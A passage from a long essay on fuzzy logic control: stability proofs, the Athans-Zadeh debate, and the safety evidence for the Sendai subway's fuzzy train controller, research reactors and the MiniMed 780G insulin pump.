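The proof applies to the model of the machine. Tanaka and Wang's main example is a cart that has to balance a metre-long pendulum upright. They approximated the equations of motion with two rules, one for a pendulum that is about upright and one for a pendulum near the horizontal. They based the second rule on an angle of 88 degrees because the cart cannot control the pendulum at 90. Their computer found a suitable P, which guarantees that the fuzzy model is stable when combined with its controller. They are more careful about the real machine, writing that a controller that works well with the model is "likely to work well" there too. The proof does not cover a sensor delay like the heater's if the model omits that delay.

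If the computer finds no P, the system may still be stable. Suppose the overlap between "small" and "big" is so wide that both rules always have half the weight. The keep-and-flip system then reduces to next = −½ × previous, which settles from any starting point. The inequalities still fail, because they contain only A₁ and A₂, not the weights. They can hold only if the system would be stable under any blending of the two rules, including strict alternation, which never occurs in this system. Engineers call such a test conservative because it rejects some stable systems.

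Kosko warned that the odds of finding a common P fall with each new rule, and saw "little hope" of finding one for large systems. For machines that change continuously rather than in steps, he offered a simpler test, in which the whole system is stable if the matrix of each rule is negative definite, meaning that the ordinary distance from the target always shrinks. This condition is stricter than stability of the individual rules, which is how Kosko describes it. The pendulum fails the test under both rules, even though each rule is stable and a common P exists. It fails because a pendulum already moving away from upright has to move further before the cart can bring it back.

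### Formulas in place of words

To obtain these proofs, designers had to replace worded conclusions with formulas. Tanaka and Wang's controller for the pendulum has two rules, with the angle in radians and the force in newtons:

- If the angle is about zero, force = 120.7 × angle + 22.7 × angular velocity.
- If the angle is near a right angle, force = 2,551.6 × angle + 764.0 × angular velocity.

An engineer can still read the conditions and see that the cart pushes much harder when the pendulum is far over. But nobody could tell by looking whether 2,551.6 is large enough or whether the two formulas blend safely. The algebra settles both questions for the model without using the names or shapes of the terms. Kosko notes that the same proofs fail if fuzzy sets replace the matrices in the conclusions.

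Because the method starts with a mathematical model, designers also gave up a selling point from the boom years, that fuzzy control didn't need one. Precup, Nguyen and Blažič attribute the growth of model-based fuzzy control to the lack of a systematic way to analyse the stability of model-free fuzzy control.

Giron-Sierra and Ortega trace stability analysis of Mamdani controllers back to 1978, when Walter Kickert and Mamdani treated such a controller as a relay with many levels and used an approximate method to predict oscillation. Other researchers used the circle criterion, showing that the controller's response curve lies between two straight lines and then checking that the machine would be stable with any curve between them. Both methods need a model of the machine, and both begin by turning the worded rules into a curve. A designer could therefore keep the words in a Mamdani controller,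 but the proof would use only the curve they produce.

Designers still make this exchange, sometimes for accuracy instead of stability. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) compares two controllers that turn a drone towards a target. Both use the same conditions, but one has worded conclusions and the other has linear formulas fitted to data. The formula version's turns were closer to the correct size, while the worded version was slightly better at turning to the correct side. For the formula version, the paper claims only that the conditions are interpretable, which is fair because the conclusions are no longer in words.

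### Athans and Zadeh

The dispute over the merits of fuzzy control culminated in a debate at a control conference in December 1998 between Zadeh and Michael Athans of MIT, who was known for his work in optimal control. They were close friends, and Zadeh had sat on Athans's thesis committee. *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate* (Abramovitch, 1999) gives an eyewitness account.

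Athans said that Mamdani controllers were good only for toy problems. Because the rules were not based on an explicit model, engineers could say little about performance or stability. The rules also copied a human operator, and he argued that control theory exists because people are often poor controllers. He also criticized Takagi-Sugeno designs, saying that their designers interpolated between good conventional controllers and then looked for a Lyapunov function to cover the result. He compared adding fuzzy logic to conventional control to having a donkey push a speeding Ferrari, and he thought most forms of gain scheduling would do better.

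Reza Langari, a panellist arguing for fuzzy control, conceded that many applications were in simple industrial processes that return to their targets without oscillating. He asked whether Athans would at least agree that fuzzy methods gave people a "semantically transparent" way to approach control problems. Athans answered that this might be true of some simple problems, but asked how it could extend to large systems or those with many variables, where he thought the approach failed. He added that teaching someone a few fuzzy rules and calling it control design was like teaching someone to use a stethoscope and letting them think they were a brain surgeon.

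Athans gave no worked case, at least in Abramovitch's account, but rule bases do grow with each added input, which supports his argument. The matrix inequalities are also hard to use on large systems, as Kosko had warned, so proofs were not an easy substitute when a rule base became too large to read. Zadeh did not address size in his rebuttal. He objected that Athans was treating everyone who had written about fuzzy control as stupid, and predicted that the subject would become a standard part of control courses.

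Zadeh based his own case for fuzzy control on a different kind of problem. He said that conventional control starts from equations, goals and constraints, while fuzzy control starts from a solution that a person already has. He regarded it as an addition to conventional methods, not a replacement. Words compress a lot of data, and people are good at using them. He urged control engineers to look beyond "set point control", which holds a quantity at a target, to "task control", which takes over something a person does, such as driving a car. He also accepted that a fuzzy solution might not work in every situation, and compared this with the many useful methods in computer science that sometimes fail.

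Karl Åström, a panelist and leading figure in conventional control, asked Zadeh whether he really believed that engineers could design effective controllers without differential equations. Zadeh replied that the designer has a fuzzy model in his head. That model may be enough to write good rules, but nobody else can check a proof against it.

Abramovitch thought Zadeh made his strongest case on task control, and Athans had fewer objections to fuzzy methods in systems closer to a human user. Abramovitch was less impressed by Zadeh's count of published papers and by his remark that people drive "with no measurements and no computation", since drivers constantly measure with their eyes and hands. He also recalled that promoters of fuzzy control had proposed replacing conventional control, which Zadeh said nobody was suggesting.

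Zadeh and Athans each argued a point on which the other could hardly beat him. Zadeh had decided before the debate not to dispute that sophisticated conventional control could outperform fuzzy control on any standard problem. Some fuzzy researchers later did dispute it. In *Neuro-Fuzzy Control Is Sometimes Better than Crisp Control*, Ursu, Tecuceanu and colleagues answered a slogan of Athans's with a controller design for the hydraulic actuators that move an aircraft's control surfaces. They presented its independence from any mathematical model as an advantage, but for Athans the lack of a model was the reason engineers could not vouch for such a controller.

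Zadeh's argument is a good reason to use fuzzy control where equations are hard to write. But it gives no assurance about the situations where a fuzzy solution fails, which matter most for a car. Abramovitch expected fuzzy control to spread through consumer products, and wrote that the knowledge and discipline of conventional control would help make sure those products worked and were safe.

### What present results cover

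Most recent theoretical work concerns Takagi-Sugeno systems and is meant to make the stability tests less conservative. *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems in the Vicinity* (2023) lists three causes of this conservatism. Researchers have to replace an infinite family of inequalities with a finite one that a computer can handle, they restrict themselves to simple forms of Lyapunov function and controller, and they often demand stability over a wide region when the machine is stable only near its target. The paper keeps the common quadratic function but derives conditions for stability close to the target. Other researchers use polynomials of higher degree, which can prove stability where no quadratic function does.

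*Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2024) brings the membership functions back into the proof. It treats the fuzzy system as two connected parts, one for the machine and one for how the degrees of membership change over time. The shape of the membership function for "small" therefore affects the result, as it did in Tanaka and Wang's experiments with the overlap, but here it enters the proof as an additional equation.

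The same mathematics applies outside fuzzy control. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) uses a quadratic function xᵀPx and a matrix inequality to prove stability for a linear system connected to any nonlinear part that stays within stated bounds. The proof holds whether or not the nonlinear part comes from worded rules.

In the keep-and-flip system with straight-line membership functions, x² + ½y² falls at every step if it starts below 0.04. This proves that the system settles from any starting point in that small region. The system also settles from the earlier starting point of 0.45 and −0.35, but x² + ½y² is 0.26 there, so this local proof does not cover it.

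## What kept fuzzy-controlled trains, kilns and reactors safe

A designer who cannot prove that a fuzzy controller is stable can still limit the damage it could do, usually with a protection system. This is separate equipment that stops or limits a machine when it leaves safe bounds, regardless of the controller's output. Assilian's steam engine had a simple one.

When fuzzy control was used in machines that could kill people, their safety may have come from the readable rules, protection systems or the people in charge. The best evidence is from the Sendai subway, because Hitachi's engineers described both how their controller chose a brake setting and what could overrule it.

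### Choosing a brake setting at Sendai

The Sendai subway opened on 15 July 1987 with 16 stations on 13.6 kilometres of track. *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム* (佐藤, 大島 and colleagues, 1988), a joint account by the city and Hitachi, explains that Sendai could not expect the traffic of a large metropolis, so it ran each train with a single crew member to keep costs down. The fuzzy controller was the automatic train operation system (ATO), which drove the train from one station to its stop at the next. The driver could watch the platform on a monitor and had attention to spare if something went wrong.

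Stopping a train at the right place is hard because brakes vary. *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), the English version of a 1983 paper by the Hitachi engineers, puts the variation at about 30% either way, depending on the brake pads, air pressure and the train's weight. With the paper's figures, a train braking fully from 40 kilometres an hour would stop in about 43 metres with normal brakes, 62 with weak brakes and 33 with strong brakes.

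The heater's rules go from a situation to an action. The rules that Yasunobu and colleagues wrote for trains start with a possible action and ask what it would lead to. Each rule names one brake setting and the predicted results that would justify it, for example "if choosing this setting would give a comfortable ride and an accurate stop, choose it". The controller repeats four steps every tenth of a second:

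1. It predicts what would happen with each brake setting that the rules propose.
2. It rates the predictions from 0 to 1 for comfort, stopping accuracy and running time.
3. It gives each rule the lowest of the ratings in its condition.
4. It carries out the order of the rule with the highest result.

There are two ratings for stopping accuracy. If s is the distance by which the train would miss its mark and E is the permitted error, they are

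good stop = 1 if s is no more than E, and otherwise E/s

accurate stop = E/(s + E)

The rule for keeping the current brake setting uses "good stop", while the rules for changing it, by up to three settings at a time, use the stricter "accurate stop".

Suppose a train is moving at 10 kilometres an hour, 5 metres from its stopping mark, with the brake on the fourth of nine settings. Suppose also that it is allowed to miss the mark by up to 30 centimetres, that each setting adds a ninth of the normal maximum braking, and that the brakes respond at once. The brake setting last changed long enough ago that the comfort rating is at its maximum.

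| Brake setting | Predicted stop | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 metres too far | 0.09 |
| 4 (no change) | 1.1 metres too far | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.1 metres short | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.9 metres short | 0.24 |

The controller moves the brake to setting 5. If it had predicted that setting 4 would stop the train within 30 centimetres of the target, setting 4 would have been rated 1, and no change could have rated higher. The controller therefore keeps the current setting when the train is going to stop well enough, much as a skilled driver does.

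This design avoids one of the heater's problems because the controller applies a single rule instead of blending several. An engineer can therefore explain an order by naming the chosen rule and its predicted stop. But nobody can tell which rule the controller will choose without making the predictions, which requires a model of the train. The controller updates its model during the journey. Once a brake setting has stayed the same for about two seconds, it uses the distance travelled to calculate how strongly the brakes are acting. The most famous fuzzy controller of the boom years thus depended on the kind of model that promoters said fuzzy control did not need.

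The comfort formula also limits what the controller can do in an emergency. For one second after any change of setting, the comfort rating for another change is zero. A rule's overall rating is the lowest of its individual ratings, so during that second the controller cannot change the brake again, however far the train is going to overshoot. The delay makes the ride more comfortable for standing passengers, but it would be a poor design if this controller alone had to prevent collisions.

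### Simulations and test runs

Yasunobu and colleagues compared their controller in simulation with a PID controller of the kind already used on trains. They varied the brakes' strength by 30% either way and tried a level track and 0.5% slopes up and down. The fuzzy controller changed the brake setting about half as often and stopped within about 10 centimetres of the mark. The PID controller was better at following a set speed under disturbance, but the engineers did not consider this important for driving a train.

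The engineers' explanation for the result has little to do with fuzzy sets. The PID controller followed a speed curve calculated for an average train, so it had to keep correcting whenever the real train differed. The fuzzy controller aimed directly at the stopping point. A conventional program could make the same predictions and choose a setting with an ordinary formula, but the engineers did not compare their controller with one. The simulations therefore support the design as a whole but do not show how much the fuzzy part contributed.

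Hitachi later simulated complete journeys in both directions along a line in "S City", with 17 stations. 大村, 秋山 and 小野関 (1986), in *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向*, reported these results:

| | Fuzzy, first direction | PID, first direction | Fuzzy, second direction | PID, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stopping error (cm) | 10.5 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 34.4 |
| Standard deviation of stopping error (cm) | 5.4 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
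| Journey time (minutes:seconds) | 28:01 | 28:01 | 27:58 | 28:03 |
| Electricity used (kWh) | 95.0 | 97.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |

The fuzzy controller again did better, although one of its stops was 25 centimetres out. It saved 2% to 3% of the electricity without slowing the journey. In 1990, Togai showed American customers slides with larger figures, a 10% saving in power and a threefold improvement in stopping accuracy. In Hitachi's simulations, the spread of the stopping errors fell by a factor of 2.1 in one direction and 1.5 in the other. Togai may have used a different comparison, but the slides do not give one.

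According to Togai, Hitachi first proposed the system to the government in 1978 and received permission to operate it after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. These tests were probably a good way to find faults in the rules and the predictions, but they could not have shown that the controller was safe enough on its own. Even 3,000 perfect runs would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate higher than about one in 1,000 runs, and a subway line makes 1,000 runs within days. The simulations could add confidence only as far as the simulated train and its faults resembled the real ones.

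### The separate speed limit

The fuzzy controller drove the train, but a second system enforced the speed limit. 佐藤 and colleagues write that automatic train control (ATC) backed up automatic train operation (ATO). According to a press notice from Sendai's transport bureau (仙台市交通局), *地下鉄南北線のオーバーランについて* (2020), ATO normally handles the whole trip between stations, while ATC shows the driver the current speed limit and automatically brakes the train if it exceeds that limit.

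ATC compares a train's speed with a limit, without prediction or worded ratings. Equipment along the track detects trains and sends the permitted speed to the train through the track. On board, a receiver picks up this limit, and a circuit compares it with the speed measured at the wheels. If the train is too fast, the circuit operates a relay that triggers the brakes. 大村 and colleagues describe a chip that Hitachi made for this comparison. The chip also allowed for wheel diameter, detected a train rolling backwards, and checked for a broken wire to the speed sensor. Without the wire check, a moving train could register as stationary, and the circuit would not trigger the brakes even if the train was speeding.

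The engineers took care to keep the circuit fail-safe when they made it smaller, so that a fault would stop the train. They put ATC and the fuzzy ATO in separate halves of the equipment cabinet.

ATC follows a rule anybody can read, which is to brake if the train is too fast. It protects passengers because it can overrule the ATO and its designers considered what happens when it fails. An equally simple rule inside the fuzzy controller would not have had those properties.

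The fuzzy controller had a rating called "safety". Togai's diagram of the full system shows it beside comfort, energy saving, running time and stopping accuracy, and it appears to depend on how soon the train will reach a lower speed limit. As 大村 and colleagues describe it, the controller adds up the ratings for each possible command and picks the highest total, whereas the 1983 version took the lowest rating in each rule. With a sum, a high rating for comfort can make up for a lower one for safety. ATC, by contrast, brakes a speeding train regardless of comfort.

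Hitachi also divided the ATO between two loosely connected microprocessors, one for driving and one for data and passenger announcements, so that if either failed, the other could carry on and the lone driver would not have to do everything at once. The city has since added or kept other safeguards that do not depend on the ATO's rules. 仙台市交通局's *高速鉄道安全報告書* (2024), its annual safety report, describes platform barriers at every station and a system that automatically stops trains when it detects a strong earthquake or receives an official warning of one.

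Trains with other kinds of controller use the same arrangement. *Energy-saving Train Control System* (Yoshimoto, Hiroishi and colleagues, 2009) describes a Mitsubishi Electric ATO that uses an expert system modelled on a veteran driver. The ATO drives the train while a signalling system, usually ATC, ensures safety. Railways using other methods relied on ATC, as Sendai did, so readable fuzzy rules were not what made automatic trains acceptable.

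### The record in service

The bureau's safety report covers the original line and a second one that opened later. It lists no legally reportable accidents or incidents in the financial year 2023, one in 2022 and three in 2021. All four were service disruptions rather than collisions, derailments or fires. 仙台市交通局's *南北線の漏電による全線運休事故に関する調査結果報告書* (2018) traced an earlier shutdown of the whole original line to a damaged power cable.

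These figures suggest that the subway is safe, but they provide little evidence about fuzzy control. The report does not mention which method the ATO uses, and a railway with good signalling, maintenance and training can have an excellent safety record with an ordinary controller.

Sendai's drivers turn off the fuzzy controller about once a month and drive by hand to keep up their skills, with passengers aboard and ATC switched on, which allows a small comparison. On 31 December 2020, a driver practising this way on the original line ran 23 metres past the mark at Nagamachi-Itchome station, reversed the train, let the passengers off and on, and left 1 minute and 27 seconds late. 仙台市交通局's *地下鉄東西線のオーバーランについて* (2024) reports that a driver practising by hand on the second line overshot by 30 metres.

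In both cases, ATC was on but did not prevent the overrun, because it enforces speed limits and leaves the exact stopping place to the driver or the ATO. So a protection system covers only the dangers its designers built it to handle. Here, the mistakes it didn't cover briefly delayed about 220 passengers.

The consequences could have been much worse on an Osaka line when staff switched off ATC. Its trains also normally ran under ATO within the limits set by ATC. *重大インシデント調査事例*, a case summary by Japan's transport safety board, describes how a train's faulty ATC applied the brakes shortly after it left a station early on 15 March 2010, stopping it within about 17 metres. The control room told the driver to release ATC and continue, but staff did not introduce a backup procedure for keeping trains apart, as they should have. At the end of the journey, the train entered a route where another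 train was standing. The driver saw the danger, used the emergency brake and stopped about 60 metres short of the other train.

The city's own inquiry report, 大阪市交通局's *長堀鶴見緑地線の人的ミスによるインシデント調査対策委員会報告書* (2011), attributes the incident to human error in its title and adds that the train had damaged a set of points on the way.

The incident complicates the claim that protection systems keep trains safe, though it is not evidence for or against fuzzy control. People can switch a protection system off for what seems a good reason, and in Osaka the last safeguard was then a driver looking ahead. Sendai regularly takes its automatic driver out of use, and the recorded result is an occasional misplaced stop, whereas a single journey in Osaka without ATC or its backup procedure nearly ended in a collision. These incidents are too few to measure either risk, but they fit the view that Sendai's passengers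 depended far more on ATC than on the fuzzy rules.

### Cement kilns

Cement kilns are harder to judge. A rotary kiln heats limestone and clay in a long turning tube, and operators traditionally adjusted it by experience. Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard, engineers in Denmark, applied fuzzy control to kilns around 1980. Togai's list of Japanese companies also has an entry for kiln control, but it gives no test results, safeguards or accident figures.

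A kiln changes more slowly than a train, so an operator has more time to notice a bad command and take over. The operator is therefore a plausible safeguard, and readable rules could help them. But a kiln's inclusion on a vendor's list of applications does not show whether operators used the rules to catch mistakes, or whether separate equipment would have stopped a dangerous kiln if they had missed one.

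### Research reactors

Reactors come closer to Sendai in the harm they could do. A reactor controller adjusts power by moving rods that absorb neutrons. This changes the reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from just sustaining itself. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactors also have separate shutdown equipment that can insert rods when power or another measurement passes a limit. So however well or badly a controller performs in an experiment, it need not be the only protection against an accident.

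The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested fuzzy control on its 5-megawatt research reactor. Bernard, Ray and colleagues (1985), in *Design and Experimental Evaluation of a "Fuzzy" System for the Control*, compared the fuzzy controller with a non-fuzzy one of identical structure. The fuzzy controller performed better under degraded conditions, was less sensitive to noise and moved the rod mechanism less. It also changed the reactor's power smoothly, without overshooting, and coped with deliberately introduced disturbances.

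This was close to the direct comparison that Abramovitch said nine years later he had never seen. It is better evidence for fuzzy logic than the Sendai simulations because its two controllers shared a structure. It also agrees with Abramovitch's view that gradual blending was the one advantage that belonged to fuzzy logic itself. Without blending, a noisy measurement can make the controller's orders jump. But the experiment measured how well the controllers regulated power, which is only part of safety.

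John Bernard, who led the work, then compared rule-based control with analytic control, which calculates its commands from equations describing the reactor, in *Use of a rule-based system for process control* (1988). He considered what each approach required of plant engineers and control specialists, how they acquired the necessary knowledge, and how they tested the result. He thought rule-based systems were generally more robust, but he wanted them as backups for analytic controllers, not replacements, and as a way to give operators the reasons for automatic actions.

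For Bernard, then, the purpose of readability was to help an operator understand what the automatic system was doing. That could improve safety, for instance if an operator recognised that the controller was acting on a bad measurement. Researchers would have to test this benefit with operators, because in the experiments on insulin advice and apartment prices, people who saw a system's reasoning did not reliably catch its mistakes.

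The fuzzy rules were also only one part of MIT's research on reactor control, which began in the late 1970s. MIT's *Controller System to Aid Diagnostics*, a set of course notes, lists rule-based control alongside methods for checking sensor signals against calculated values, operating despite faults, and limiting reactivity. A limit on reactivity addresses a danger that readable rules do not remove. An operator may agree that the controller should raise the power, but how far it can safely raise reactivity depends on the physics of the reactor and on how quickly the rods can reverse the rise.

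### Belgium's BR1 and the regulators

Other nuclear engineers gave fuzzy controllers more limited tasks. Ruan (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering*, reviewed work in several countries. At Fugen, a Japanese reactor that generated 165 megawatts of electricity, a fuzzy feed-water controller helped operators hold the water level in the steam drum more effectively than a conventional PI controller had. In South Korea, researchers tried a self-tuning fuzzy controller on a simulated steam generator. *Application of fuzzy logic in nuclear reactor control Part I* also presents fuzzy logic as a way to assist control-room operators, using rules that record operators' skill.

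Ruan worked at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, which in 1995 began a project to control the power of BR1, the country's first research reactor. *Controlling the power output of a nuclear reactor with fuzzy logic* reports that the researchers first compared a fuzzy controller with BR1's classical one, then tested a hardware version on the reactor. Their final aim was an "optimised and intrinsically safe controller". Ruan reports that early experiments showed the potential to replace the control-room operators and automate the whole process.

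The ambition to replace operators with a fuzzy controller conflicts with the idea that readable rules keep a system safe by letting operators supervise it. Once replaced, operators can't use their understanding of the rules to intervene, so somebody has to establish beforehand that the controller and its protection system are sufficient.

Regulators were the main obstacle to fuzzy control in reactors. *Fuzzy-logic control applications to the Belgian reactor 1(BR1)* states that very strict safety rules prevented researchers from introducing new fuzzy methods quickly. Ruan gives the same reason and describes nuclear applications of fuzzy control as still in their infancy, though research on the reactor could prepare the way for its use in power stations. The people working on BR1 valued fuzzy control for its robustness and its use of human experience, but they still expected lengthy testing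 and did not report that readable rules made approval easy.

Here too, tuning could change what the words in the rules meant. In a paper Ruan reviews, Sharif Heger and colleagues presented a controller that tuned itself by moving the centres of its output sets. They kept the rules unchanged to preserve the operators' expertise. An operator would therefore read the same instruction before and after tuning, but the rod movement it produced could be larger or smaller. The researchers obtained similar improvements when raising and lowering power, in simulations and in actual tests.

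Schildt, another contributor to Ruan's review, argued directly from simple rules to safety. He designed a fuzzy controller for safety-critical processes, especially in nuclear power stations. He argued that engineers would have a realistic chance of checking all of its software, because such a controller needs relatively few rules and the software can be divided into three parts: standard fuzzy calculations, the operating system and the contents of the rule base. He also thought there was enough stability theory to make the approach promising.

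This argument is stronger than the claim that an operator can read the rules, because inspectors have a definite task and a limited amount to check. But a successful check would show only that the software follows the rules as written, and those rules could still be wrong for the reactor. Besides the rule base, Schildt relied on a monitoring function and a watchdog, a device that reacts when a program stops responding in time.

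## How a fuzzy insulin controller was tested and approved

Medical regulators have approved the MiniMed 780G, an insulin pump from the American company Medtronic whose controller can kill the user if it malfunctions. Part of its dosing program developed from fuzzy-logic rules that doctors in Israel helped write.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take it. Too much insulin pushes glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death. Too little lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), and values below 54 are seriously low.

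In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin reports glucose every five minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The pump gives a slow background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses). Insulin takes time to start working, then keeps working for hours, and the pump can't take a dose back. A program that keeps adding insulin because glucose has not fallen yet can overshoot, like the heater with the slow sensor.

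### Rules from the clinic

Atlas, Nimri and colleagues (2010), in *MD-Logic Artificial Pancreas System*, described a fuzzy controller meant to imitate how diabetes specialists reason. It worked in three stages:

1. The team used several days of a patient's records to choose personal settings, including the usual basal plan and the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose.
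2. Fuzzy rules, worded together with medical staff, took four inputs: the present and predicted glucose levels, and the past and predicted trends. Each rule ordered a percentage change in basal insulin and a percentage of a calculated bolus.
3. A second module turned the percentages into a dose. It took account of the target, the insulin already given and a set of safety constraints, and it looked for glucose patterns that indicated a meal.

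The dose depends on the patient's settings as well as the rules. Suppose a rule calls for half the calculated bolus when a patient is at 200 mg/dl with a target of 110. With the correction factor set to 45, the full bolus is 90/45, or 2 units, and the patient gets 1 unit. If the patient's true correction factor is 90, the full bolus should have been 1 unit and the half dose 0.5, so the patient gets twice the intended dose. A doctor could read the rule and agree with it but miss the error, because the error is in the correction factor setting.

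The settings could also change, because Miller, Nimri and colleagues, in *Automatic learning algorithm for the MD-logic artificial pancreas system*, added a program that adjusted treatment to the patient's changing response. By the time patients tried the system at home, it also had a module that warned of approaching low glucose and persistent high glucose. *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use* lists this alerts module separately from the fuzzy algorithm.

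### The first trials

Atlas and colleagues tested the controller on seven adults in 14 supervised sessions, most of them eight hours long. A diabetes specialist had to approve each dose before the pump delivered it, and the specialists approved every one. This was a strong safeguard, but nobody can sit with a patient at home and check the controller's orders every five minutes.

Two of the adults also stayed for 24 hours. Their glucose was in the target range 73% of the time, compared with 70.5% at home over the three days before. It never fell below 70, whereas at home it had been that low 15.3% of the time. But it was above 180 for 27% of the time, nearly double the 14.2% at home, so the controller had avoided lows partly by letting glucose run higher. Atlas and colleagues attributed the highs to meals, because the system had to detect a meal from the glucose readings before it could respond.

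A larger trial, *Nocturnal glucose control with an artificial pancreas at a diabetes camp* (2013), appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine. It compared MD-Logic with a sensor-augmented pump, which shows the sensor's readings but leaves the dosing to people. The 56 patients, aged 10 to 18, used each system for one night, in random order. They had seven episodes of glucose below 63 mg/dl on the MD-Logic nights and 22 on the other nights, with no serious adverse events. *Night glucose control with MD-Logic artificial pancreas in home setting* (Nimri, Muller and colleagues, 2014) then repeated the comparison in patients' homes, in another randomised crossover trial.

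The camp trial is good evidence that automatic dosing helped overnight. The other pump had no automatic controller, so the trial doesn't show that fuzzy logic works better than other automatic methods. One night per patient was also far too short to show how often a rare failure would occur.

### How much of the fuzzy method is in the 780G

The Israeli team's work passed to DreaMed Diabetes, a company launched in 2014. According to the news site ISRAEL21c, its first product, GlucoSitter, used the MD-Logic algorithm and had a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in Europe. In April 2015 the company announced that Medtronic had bought an exclusive licence to use MD-Logic in its pumps and would invest 2 million dollars (*Dreamed Licenses Artificial Pancreas Tech to Medtech Giant Medtronic*).

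Sean Salmon, the head of Medtronic's diabetes business, told the magazine Desang in 2021 that DreaMed "gave us the algorithm" for the 780G. The company's current wording is weaker. MiniMed's *What are automated insulin delivery systems?* (2026) says the algorithm "includes technology developed by DreaMed Diabetes".

Medical researchers describe the product in different ways. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* lists it as a PID controller that accounts for insulin already given, with automatic correction boluses. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* also calls it a PID controller, with adaptive limits on insulin. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* treats MD-Logic as the basis of an advanced system that adjusts basal insulin and gives automatic corrections. Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term use of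 Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, combine the two accounts and describe a PID algorithm "combined with fuzzy logic features".

Their description fits the company's documents best. Medtronic already had a PID-based pump, the 670G, and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records show that it modified that pump's algorithm to make the new one. The automatic corrections were among the additions, so DreaMed's work is most likely there, though these documents don't show which calculations came from DreaMed. Jennifer McVean of Medtronic told the patient organisation T1D Exchange that the system goes through "a mathematical formula" for each correction. That doesn't rule out fuzzy rules, since the heater's nine rules also reduce to a formula, but patients and doctors have no way to read any rules the 780G uses.

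### A trial with the same pump and sensor

The FLAIR trial, which compared the 670G's algorithm with the 780G's, links the two names because its investigators registered it as a study of home use of the "MD-logic automated insulin delivery system". *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that 113 patients aged 14 to 29 used each algorithm for three months, in random order, with the same model of pump and sensor. Their glucose was in range 67% of the time with the 780G's algorithm and 63% with the 670G's, and they spent no more time at seriously low levels.

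This comes close to the comparison Abramovitch had asked for, in which only the program changes, but it can't isolate the effect of the fuzzy part. Unlike the old program, the new one also allowed a lower glucose target and gave correction boluses. A PID controller with the same additions might have improved results as much.

### What the FDA examined

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023) explains why the agency approved the 780G on 21 April 2023. The main clinical evidence was a trial at 19 American centres with patients aged 7 to 75, who used the study pump for two weeks without automatic corrections and then for 90 days with them. The agency also considered a small randomised trial by Matejko and colleagues, in which adults who injected insulin and tested their blood by hand either switched to the 780G or carried on as before.

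| Group | Patients | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trial, ages 7–17 | 160 | 59.4% before, 70.3% after | 2.7% before, 2.7% after |
| Main trial, ages 18–75 | 128 | 70.5% before, 75.0% after | 3.4% before, 2.3% after |
| Switched to the 780G | 20 | 69.3% before, 85.0% after | 8.7% before, 2.1% after |
| Stayed on injections | 17 | 62.8% before, 61.5% after | 7.5% before, 8.1% after |

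The main trial had no control group and tested no hypothesis. Patients may have improved partly because they were getting used to the pump or because staff kept calling them. For this reason, the FDA acknowledged "residual uncertainty" about both the benefits and the risks. The randomised trial has a control group, but patients who switched gained a pump, a continuous sensor and an algorithm all at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the algorithm helped, a problem Pease had also raised about washing machines.

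One patient in the main trial had a severe low during the first two weeks, when the pump was in manual mode, after not responding to the alerts. No patient had a severe low during the 90 days of automatic dosing, and none had ketoacidosis at any point. That is reassuring, but the 90 days add up to only about 70 patient-years, so the trial could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above roughly four severe lows a year per 100 patients. The trial also excluded people with a recent severe low or recent ketoacidosis, and people who don't notice when their glucose is low. It required every participant to have someone else in the building at night.

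The patients had 43 episodes of severe high glucose, and the investigators thought the device had caused 25 of them. They blamed all 25 on the infusion set, the tubing and small plastic tip that carry insulin into the body, which had become blocked, bent or pulled out. Even a careful reading of the dosing rules would not have prevented these episodes.

Medtronic also had to show that the software did what its specification required. Its engineers linked each requirement to a test, reviewed the code, tested the software in parts and as a whole, and tracked defects. People did read the program, but they read it to check that it was programmed correctly, which they would need to do for any dosing method.

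In usability tests, adults and children, some of whom had never used a pump, carried out the tasks where a mistake could do harm, and Medtronic analysed every error and near miss. This is closer to the evidence that was missing for fuzzy rule bases, because the tests involved the people who would use the device. But the tests only covered whether they could operate the pump, and nobody asked them to predict a dose or find a faulty rule. The FDA's description of the device, its account of the software tests and its conclusions on safety do not mention fuzzy logic, DreaMed or readable rules.

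The 780G reached the market earlier in Europe, where Medtronic began selling it in October 2020. The American trial ran until March 2021, so the European decision cannot have relied on the finished trial.

### Limits, alarms and the shared sensor

The 780G places fixed limits on the doses it calculates. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the pump gives an automatic correction only if basal insulin is already at its maximum and glucose is above 120 mg/dl. Before giving one, the pump predicts whether the dose would take glucose below 79 mg/dl within two hours. Corrections can't exceed 8% of the patient's daily insulin in 45 minutes.

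For someone who uses 40 units a day, that cap limits a mistaken dose to 3.2 units. With a correction factor of 45, this much insulin would lower glucose by 144 mg/dl, which is enough to take a patient from the middle of the target range to a life-threatening low.

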